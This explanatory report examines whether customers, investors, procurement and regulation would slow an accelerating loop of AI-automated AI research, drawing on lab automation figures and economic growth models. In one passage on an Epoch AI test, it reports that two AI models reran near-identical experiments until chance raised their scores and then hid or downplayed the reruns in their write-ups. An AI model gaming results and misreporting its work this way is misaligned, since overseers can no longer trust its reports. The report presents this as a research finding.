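# Would Demand and Funding Limit a Feedback Loop of AI-Automated Research?

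## The research feedback loop and what would count as a limit on it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. It can create a research feedback loop, in which a better model speeds up the research and the research yields a still better model. I. J. Good, one of the first computer scientists, described this idea in 1964, when he predicted that a machine cleverer than any person would "unquestionably" bring an "intelligence explosion". For most of the time since, nobody could test the idea. By 2026 the leading AI companies had given their own models a large part of the work and had begun to publish figures on it.

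Companies still pay for chips, electricity and staff out of sales and investment, and governments decide some of what they may build and sell. Customers, investors and governments might hold the loop back, but both "hold back" and "the loop" can mean several things.

### How AI research is done, and which parts AI does

Someone has an idea, such as a new way to reward a model during training. Engineers write the code and gather the data to test it, run the test on a small scale, watch for crashes and read the results. Ideas that do well in the tests go into the large, expensive training run that produces the next model. Experimental compute is the computing power used for the tests, as opposed to the final training run or serving customers.

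*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. The research group Epoch AI has a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI uses that list to classify its own agents' work, under the headings decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

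AI entered the research cycle in its middle stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Claude is also very good at pursuing a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

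*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what agents write there. That division of work is changing, though. In one Anthropic project, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

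### How far automation had gone by late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports how often agents succeeded at jobs the company's researchers actually gave them, grouped by how long each job would take a person. In October agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour jobs without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour jobs, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The kind of task matters as much as its length. Agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The rise would overstate the gain in ability if they learned to choose jobs that suit agents, and understate it if they began delegating harder ones.

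Anthropic measures the share of all its research and development in which AI takes the lead. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this index as a public gauge, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how it works in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and models carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% and ran nothing with full autonomy. The exact figure rests on weak evidence because Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, but the size of the increase over six months is harder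 to dismiss.

Both of those figures concern ordinary work inside a company. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a harder test by Epoch AI of whether a model can invent a worthwhile training method from scratch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and were asked to beat a strong baseline. Their methods were compared with a recent human invention that neither had seen, a technique by which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also reran near-identical experiments until chance lifted the score, and their write-ups hid or played down the reruns. Newer models that already knew the human method still fell short of it, so implementing an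 idea was a problem as well as coming up with one. The test covers only one task and one comparison method, and Owen and Bye expect scores to climb quickly. The result fits the complaint in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that most tests of AI researchers use narrow tasks whose success is easy to check.

None of these figures measures how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of that 74%, so the true speed-up may be higher. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In a company poll in March, the median employee had estimated a fourfold gain in personal output, but Anthropic thought that was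 too high.

### Four conditions that do not imply one another

People often call all of this "recursive self-improvement". The term is close to useless for careful argument. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, notes that some writers apply it to any feedback at all and others only to fully autonomous growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace it with narrower terms, and Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, supply a definition of full automation:

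- **Automatability**: AI could, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost.
- **Full automation**: AI systems actually drive the entire research and development process.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration**: AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training.
- **Intelligence explosion**: AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is the mathematical sense. Toner and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for extremely rapid compounding growth.

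One of these steps does not necessarily lead to the next, although Good assumed it did when he went straight from the clever machine to the explosion. The example of an imaginary AI company shows where the sequence breaks down.

Suppose the company's model can do everything its researchers do at the same cost, but the law requires a person to approve every experiment. Research is then automatable but not fully automated, because people must stay in the process. Cunningham and colleagues make the more general point that slow adoption or regulation can keep humans employed in work that machines could do.

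Without the law, the model runs all of the company's research. It takes 12 months to double algorithmic efficiency, which means halving the computing power needed to train a model of given ability. Each doubling lets the model do twice as much research per month, but the easy ideas get used up, so the next doubling needs three times as much research as the last. The second doubling therefore takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows even though the research is fully automated.

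If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as much research as the last, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then just under 7, which is self-sustaining acceleration. If the pattern held forever, the intervals would add up to 48 months, and on paper the model's ability would then be infinite. But the pattern may not hold. The company may run short of experimental compute after the third doubling, or the intervals may shrink towards a floor of three months and stay there. In either case, progress would have accelerated without an explosion. By the rough calibration of Cunningham and colleagues, feedback in 2026 was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it was growing stronger. The growth models behind that estimate also show where money enters the feedback loop.

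### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The most direct measure is the calendar time between two such milestones, but nobody can calculate it until both have passed. Until then, people track several proxies.

One proxy is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Anthropic estimates that it doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven on the earlier trend. The measure is becoming less precise for the most capable models. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of the available tasks. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are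 improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Another proxy is an index of overall capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A third is algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year.

Takeoff speed concerns how quickly AI's capabilities advance. Some people would rather measure it by economic growth, but that mixes up AI's capabilities with their effects on the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates what AI can do from how widely people deploy it and how far it transforms society. Customers who are slow to adopt AI delay its deployment and its effects on society almost by definition.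 Whether they also slow the advance of its capabilities is much less obvious.

### Four brakes and three effects

An institutional brake is a limit on the loop that buyers, investors or governments set, as opposed to a limit in the chips or the algorithms. If a chip factory is already running flat out, that is a physical limit. If no bank will lend for a second factory, that is an institutional one. Four brakes come up again and again:

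- **Customer uptake**: firms and households take time to find uses for a new model and pay for it, which limits revenue.
- **Procurement**: governments and large organisations buy through budgets, tenders and security reviews that can outlast a generation of models.
- **Capital allocation**: investors and lenders decide how much computing capacity a company can build ahead of its revenue.
- **Regulation**: laws, permits and court orders can restrict what a company trains, sells or builds.

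A brake can affect the loop in three ways. It can prevent self-sustaining acceleration from starting, let the acceleration start but lower the growth rate, or delay the whole course of events without changing its speed. The accelerating version of the imaginary company gives a simple example of each.

If the company needs a government contract to pay for its first research cluster and the agency signs a year late, every doubling shifts a year later, but the intervals between doublings stay the same. If cautious investors instead leave the company with a quarter less research capacity at every stage than it would otherwise have had, and research output falls in proportion, every doubling takes a third longer. The company still accelerates, but from a slower start. If a regulator requires human approval of each experiment and the supply of qualified reviewers barely grows, a better model might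 add only 20% to the research the company completes per month, while the next doubling needs 50% more research than the last. The first doubling would still arrive on time, but progress would slow after that.

| Case | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Months from 1st to 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No brake | month 12 | 21 | 28 | 33 | 21 |
| Contract a year late | month 24 | 33 | 40 | 45 | 21 |
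| A quarter less capacity | month 16 | 28 | 37 | 44 | 28 |
| Human approval of every experiment | month 12 | 27 | 46 | 69 | 57 |

The late contract and the thin funding put the fourth doubling at almost the same date, so the date alone doesn't distinguish their effects. The last column does, and it is the column that bears on takeoff speed. An early reading can also mislead by missing a limit, since the company under the approval rule looks unaffected at month 12.

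Real cases will be less clear-cut than the table. A shift may also change the loop's speed, because a company that keeps receiving chips while it waits for permission starts later with more computing power and may then go faster. Companies can also redirect resources, so the size of a restriction on paper is a poor guide to its effect on the loop. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to high-security research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week the chips allotted to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%, but work on other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, so the total hardly changed. This example covers only one week under a rule the company had set for itself, and it measures computing use, not discoveries. The displaced work may have been more valuable than the work that replaced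 it.

One view is that the four brakes would hardly affect takeoff speed, because a company that already has enough chips can let its models improve the algorithms without waiting for a customer, a lender or a permit. The other is that they would slow takeoff a great deal, because each round of research needs more computing power than the last, and the people who fund and permit that power don't act faster just because the models do.

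## Where money enters the loop

Which of those views is closer to the truth depends on how strong the feedback would be if the stock of chips never grew. To help answer this, Cunningham and colleagues start with a model of research that involves neither AI nor a budget, then add one piece at a time. This separates the feedback that runs through money from the feedback that runs through algorithms.

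### From algorithms to revenue

They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, researchers produce a flow of improvements that add to a stock of technology, here algorithmic efficiency. The stock also affects the flow, because old discoveries can supply tools for new ones or use up the easy ideas. Economists measure this effect with the elasticity of discovery to algorithmic efficiency, which is the percentage by which the flow of improvements changes when efficiency rises by 1% and the number of researchers stays the same.

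The growth rate is the flow divided by the stock, so growth speeds up by itself if a 1% rise in the stock raises the flow by more than 1%. If it raises the flow by exactly 1%, growth stays constant. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the flow rises by well under 1%, and steady progress has taken ever more researchers. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1% when people do all the research.

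The next part of the loop is AI capability, which depends on algorithms and training compute. In the core loop, better algorithms produce a more capable model, which does some of the research alongside people and finds still better algorithms. Training compute stays fixed at this stage, so the core loop doesn't depend on a bigger budget.

Research could keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models the amount of AI labour as the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to run one AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so the workforce grows through its own discoveries. This version assumes that the AI researchers become more numerous but no more capable, so the result is something of a lower bound.

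Cunningham and colleagues also add three other inputs that can run short: data, experimental compute, and inference compute (the computing power that runs finished models, here the AI researchers themselves). These additions don't change the formula for the core loop, but they give reasons the loop might weaken. For example, a thousand AI researchers sharing a small team's chips would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

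More capable AI raises output, which pays for the chips and data that produce more capable AI and faster research. "Output" can mean the whole economy's GDP or one AI company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the company version of the loop is plainly happening already, and that it can drive AI progress before AI has much effect on GDP. They also suggest treating output as a company's budget, whatever its source. That definition fits 2026 best, since AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment.

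### Why the strengths multiply

Each link in a loop has its own elasticity, and the strength of the whole loop is the product of these elasticities. Suppose algorithms that are 1% better raise capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises the flow of discoveries by 0.3%. Then 1% better algorithms raise the flow of discoveries by 0.6%. Because the elasticities multiply, a loop has no strength if any one of them is zero. For example, if better models brought in no extra money, the economic loop would have zero strength however cheap chips became. When loops run side by side, their strengths add.

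*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses a small example to show why 1 is also the threshold for loops that involve reinvestment. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that, 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs reach 400, 1% growth takes 4 units, so output must have doubled to 40 to keep that rate, and more than doubled for growth to accelerate. This result depends on the system always reinvesting a tenth of its output.

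For AI, the full condition of Cunningham and colleagues has three terms, which must add up to more than 1. It needs a letter for each elasticity:

- *s*: the response of discovery to the algorithms already found
- *d*: the response of discovery to AI capability
- *a*: the response of capability to better algorithms
- *t* and *q*: the response of capability to training compute and to data
- *e* and *k*: the response of discovery to experimental compute and to inference compute
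- *y*: the response of output, or of a company's budget, to capability

| Loop | Route | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Core | algorithms → capability → discovery → algorithms | *d* × *a* ÷ (1 − *s*) |
| Indirect economic | capability → money → training compute and data → capability | *y* × (*t* + *q*) |
| Direct economic | capability → money → experimental and inference compute → discovery → capability | *a* × *y* × (*e* + *k*) ÷ (1 − *s*) |

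For growth to hold steady, discovery must rise by 1% whenever algorithms improve by 1%. Existing algorithms supply a fraction *s* of that increase without help from AI, and AI has to supply the remaining 1 − *s*, which is why the formula divides by that amount. If ideas quickly get harder to find, *s* is low and AI has to supply more.

In the indirect economic loop, a company spends its revenue on ever larger training runs without changing its methods. If customers paid enough for each improvement, its progress could accelerate without any new discoveries. In the direct economic loop, the money buys more experiments and more AI researchers. Customers and investors affect the condition only through these two loops, because both contain *y* and the core loop doesn't.

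### Working the numbers

To quantify the core loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single measure called research effort. The loop then becomes a product of three numbers.

One factor is the return to research, meaning how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Research inputs have grown at a similar rate, with staff at the leading companies growing two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Because these growth rates are roughly equal, the return is about 1.

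Another is how much capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, responds to better algorithms. Across past models, doubling the training compute added about 4.5 points to the index, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on the scale the calculation uses. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index as much as doubling compute. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a point is a little under four weeks of progress.

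The last number is how much research effort increases with each point of capability. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by the time it was released, Anthropic's engineers had estimated a fourfold gain in their own output. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded.

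The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. Without new money, the core loop would reach 1 only if each point added at least 15% to research effort.

At 0.59, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would make the imaginary company's research effort about one and a half times as large, but the next doubling would need twice as much research as the last. If the company wastes no effort on duplicated work and its first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 16 and the one after that about 21. Progress continues but slows, unless somebody pays for more chips or people.

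Nobody has a good estimate of *y*, which is how much a company's budget grows with each index point, so the table uses three invented values. The table leaves out data and the direct economic loop, and gives training compute the same elasticity of 6.5.

| Budget gain per index point | Core loop | Indirect economic loop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.585 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 3% | 0.585 | 0.195 | 0.78 |
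| 7% | 0.585 | 0.455 | 1.04 |

The sum crosses 1 at a budget gain of about 6.4% a point. At 14 points a year, a gain of 3% a point makes a budget grow about 1.5-fold annually, and 7% makes it grow about 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues put the revenue growth of leading AI companies at around threefold a year, which would come to almost 8% a point if better models caused all of it. They surely didn't, because some of that revenue came from customers who were still finding uses for models they already had. So 7% is conceivable, but it would mean that better models caused nearly all of the growth.

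Leaving out the direct economic loop makes the sums too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the other two thirds of research spending buys computing power, and companies spend in proportion to what each input contributes, the direct loop would add about 0.13 to the 3% row and 0.30 to the 7% row, bringing the totals to 0.91 and 1.34. The break-even budget gain would then fall below 4% per point.

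But the part of the direct loop that pays for more AI researchers may be weak. METR measured how much extra spending helps when AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early, then made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People gained about 1% in speed for every $2,500 of labour, and their returns fell much more slowly than the agents' did.

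### How firm the numbers are

The 6.5 is the best measured of the inputs. The 9% is much less certain, and the people who estimated it think it is too high for the period it covers. Like Anthropic, they consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, and a gain in engineers' output is larger than the gain in research as a whole. If research effort had only doubled over those 16 points, each point would have added a little over 4%, and the core loop would be about 0.28. The company's budget would then need to grow by 11% per point for it to cross the threshold through the indirect loop.

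Cunningham and colleagues also think the response has been increasing, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the latest eight points, each would have been worth about 17%, above the 15% needed. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote the paper describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They say the effect of better models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain relationship, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

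The return to research is no more certain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year, for the entire process of making a model. With the other two numbers unchanged, the low estimate gives a core loop of about 0.2 and the high one gives about 1.2. With the low estimate, it would be hard to bring the sum to 1 even with generous funding, while with the high one the company would need no extra funding. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

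A newer calibration gives a higher figure for feedback on fixed chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two ways AI can contribute more to research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company's chips provide the same amount of AI labour as before, spread over more tasks.

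Tadepalli then compares the growth of efficiency and capability with the growth of research inputs. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year while research staff rose about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, barely over the threshold. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, based mainly on the growth in METR's time horizons. In 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, 49% ended in an explosion, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

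The 1.07 and the 0.59 are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly recent gains in capability have fed back into research that people still largely direct. Tadepalli calculates how strong the feedback would become if automation continued at its recent pace until people had almost no tasks left. The core loop could be well below 1 in 2026 and above 1 a few years later. Tadepalli's model also excludes shortages of experimental and training compute, so the 1.07 applies to a company that has enough of both.

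### Narrow and broad capabilities

The discussion so far has treated capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version with two kinds. Narrow capability helps to improve algorithms, for example by finding a faster training method, while broad capability helps to produce the goods and services that people pay for, such as settling insurance claims. Only narrow capability appears in the core loop, so AI research could accelerate while the rest of the economy changed little.

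Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each algorithmic improvement reaches it and whether that share falls as algorithms improve. Suppose each 1% gain in algorithms brings 1.2% more discovery. If the benefit to broad capability shrinks by 0.3% for every 1% gain in algorithms, the corresponding figure for broad capability is only 0.9%, so algorithms accelerate without useful products doing the same. This could happen if larger training runs were enough for AI to beat people at optimising code, but practical work needed data that nobody had collected.

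Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is the more likely kind in the near term, because work in software and mathematics is easy to check and therefore easy to train on. Epoch AI's findings are consistent with this. It looked for a speed-up in several measures of AI capability and found a clear one that began around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

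The effect of slow customer uptake depends on this split. If research skill runs far ahead of useful products, there is little new to sell, so *y* is small and the economic loops are weak. Slow uptake then reduces the feedback very little, since sales were contributing little to it anyway. Slow uptake does the most damage when new models are very useful to customers but only modestly better at research, and the company depends on sales to pay for the next round. Investors complicate this a little, because they may pay for research skill long before it earns anything.

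Narrow progress may also improve AI in other areas. A system built to do well on research benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

### Automation across the whole economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of the economic loops, and Cunningham and colleagues borrow its method. It models an economy with several research sectors, in which a discovery in one sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, better chips help software research, and better software helps chip design. Ideas get harder to find in every sector, so growth can't accelerate without automation.

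Automation creates two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback runs from sector to sector, while economic feedback arises because higher output finances further research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. To check this condition, one tabulates how much a 1% rise in each accumulated input, such as software or training compute, raises the production of each of the others. The table's dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole system amplifies itself, and the threshold for explosive growth is again 1. For one company or one economy with a single stock of algorithms, this calculation gives the three-part condition above.

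Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and just 5% automation in the other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite on paper, within six years. In their 2025 note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that the return to software research is around 1 and that software alone has about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration. If software research is that close to the threshold, a little automation in other sectors could determine whether the acceleration continues.

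Automation of 5%, though it sounds small, is the part that depends on the outside world. Software research happens inside a few companies that want to automate it, while automation in other sectors requires chip makers, engineering firms and many other employers to buy AI and change how they work. The 2025 note deliberately leaves out regulation and cultural resistance, and says the true likelihood of acceleration is lower for that reason.

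### When funding does not follow output

In both models, higher output leads to more research funding without anyone having to persuade a lender, pass a budget or wait for a permit. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues let higher output finance further research. Cunningham and colleagues express the assumption as an elasticity, with spending on new chips and data rising by 1% when output rises by 1%.

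Real institutions can interfere with this in several ways, with different effects. Cautious investors might put 5% of output into new computing power instead of 10%. If they keep to 5% as output grows, the elasticity is still 1 and the 7% row of the table still sums to 1.04. The acceleration still happens, but more slowly, as it did for the imaginary company with a quarter less capacity.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the strength of the feedback separately from its delay, which is the full time between an improvement in capability and the more productive research that results. In a simple loop of the kind in the table, a longer delay makes each round take longer but doesn't change whether it exceeds the last. The economic loops have much longer delays than the core loop, because a company can install a better algorithm within days but has to sell a product,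 raise money and build a data centre before it can use more chips. This is partly why Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli both concentrate on the core loop.

The threshold moves only if funding stops keeping pace. Lenders might be more willing to finance a company's first $10 billion data centre than its first $500 billion one. If each 1% of growth in the budget therefore brought only 0.5% more spending on computing, the indirect economic loop would be half as strong, the 7% row would drop from 1.04 to 0.81, and the acceleration would fade. The sum in that row falls below 1 if spending on computing rises by less than about 0.91% for each 1% of growth in the budget. If budget growth brought no extra spending on computing, for example because a government capped the total number of chips a company could own, only the core loop's 0.59 would remain.

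These constraints affect different steps in the loop. Slow adoption by customers and slow procurement reduce *y*, the money that each gain in capability brings in. Investors can also affect *y*, because their funding is part of a company's budget. Limits on data centres make it harder to turn money into computing power. A rule requiring human approval of experiments instead weakens the core loop directly, and more money can't restore it unless it can pay for more reviewers.

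### Above and below the threshold

If the core loop is above 1, AI progress accelerates on the chips the company already has. Customers and investors can affect the speed, through how many chips the company starts with and how fast it adds more, but they can't prevent the acceleration by withholding new money. If the core loop is below 1, the economic loops have to make up the difference for progress to accelerate, and whether they do depends on funding. A weak response from buyers and lenders would be enough at 0.9, but even a strong one might not be at 0.3, and AI progress would then continue to depend on how much outside money arrived each year.

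A core loop above 1 may not free a company from its funders for good, because AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve, and further progress would depend on improving the other. Some algorithms can also improve only so far. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which the core loop rises above 1 for a while and then falls back, at which point new funding would matter again.

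The other reason is that better algorithms may need more computing power to be useful. Much recent algorithmic progress has helped large training runs far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the available training compute caps how far algorithms can raise capability. A company in that position could keep making discoveries with its existing chips, but its models would stop improving until it bought more.

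They also offer the reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept paying for larger ones, and nobody had much reason to look for anything else. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well with small runs, as university laboratories already do. It would still have to pay for staff and electricity while it searched.

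## Whether an AI company can run the loop without customers

If the core loop were above 1, an AI company could in principle stop selling anything and its models would still improve faster and faster. The case for this comes from work on the software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone bring very fast AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. The main statement of it is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote for that research institute. They asked whether a shortage of new hardware would stop the loop. They did not ask about customers, but a company that needs no new chips has much less need of new money, so the argument carries over:

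1. An AI company is the first user of its own models.
2. Its chips are already installed, and can run AI researchers as soon as a training run ends.
3. Those researchers can keep improving the algorithms without more chips.
4. The improvements compound so quickly that the company gets far ahead before its money runs out.

If all four are true, customers matter only beforehand, because they help to pay for the chips.

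### The company as its own customer

AI companies certainly use their own models first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a better model can start work on research almost immediately. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. This demand came from inside the company, so no sales team had to find it.

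Leading AI companies, which employ thousands of human researchers, also have plenty of chips to run automated ones. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a company able to train a leading model could use the same computing power to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. In 2026, Chan and colleagues estimated that a single company could run the equivalent of at least a few million top human researchers, provided that models reach expert level at about today's running costs.

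But a company may still have to pay for chips that are already installed. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing from Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI, Broadcom and others. The models treat the stock of chips as fixed, but a company that rents computing power loses it when it stops paying.

### How far algorithms could go on fixed chips

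Eth and Davidson looked at the return to research in several fields to find out whether AI researchers could keep speeding up their own work. Central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with 1.4 for image recognition. After allowing for gains left out of these figures, such as better fine-tuning, they guessed that the return for AI software was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stops growing, because past researchers had more chips for experiments every year and could make the easy discoveries at each new scale. They concluded that an explosion with a fixed number of chips is "at least decently likely".

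A company might make large gains without an explosion. Suppose AI software takes a month to double once research becomes fully automatic. With a return of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but the software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. With a return of 3, progress speeds up, and the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

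Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, puts probabilities on this. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they assume that software progress speeds up only 2 to 32 times at first, with a median of 8. The outcome then depends mainly on the return to research and on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They guess that this limit is 6 to 16 years of progress away at recent rates.

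| Progress, at recent rates | Squeezed into a year | Squeezed into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

The 60% depends heavily on the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so making three years of overall progress on fixed chips takes six years' worth of software improvement. At eight times the recent pace, that would take nine months even without further acceleration. However, the evidence for the jump is thin, and includes a survey of five AI researchers whose guesses about the speed-up in overall progress ranged from twofold to twentyfold.

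Their median return to research is 1.2, which they reach by adjusting the figure for image recognition:

| Step | Return after it |
|---|---|
| Measured efficiency gains in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also buys more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar improvements | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
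| Easy ideas used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first row is a measurement. Two judgements almost triple it and three more bring it back down, so different judgements could easily put the result on the other side of 1. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Tadepalli's simulations, which also hold chips fixed, are just as sensitive to their inputs. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

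Training time is another possible obstacle, because a large run can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could cut each run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective computing into the model. When Davidson and Houlden included this trade-off in their simulation, the probabilities hardly changed.

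### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

The step from 4 to 3 in the table is the most contentious. A company with a million AI researchers and no extra chips might just have a very long queue for experiments. How much this would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits the pace of research however many researchers there are.

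Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if they could substitute computing power for researchers. The estimate was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

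They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the largest models, rather than just computing power. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, and people usually spend more on something that has become more expensive only if they can't easily replace it. Under this assumption, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

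Both estimates use the same 27 observations, so the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be, which the data can't show. Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a press report, which said OpenAI used a third as much computing for research as for training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89, just below the line, when they calculated the cost of computing another way.

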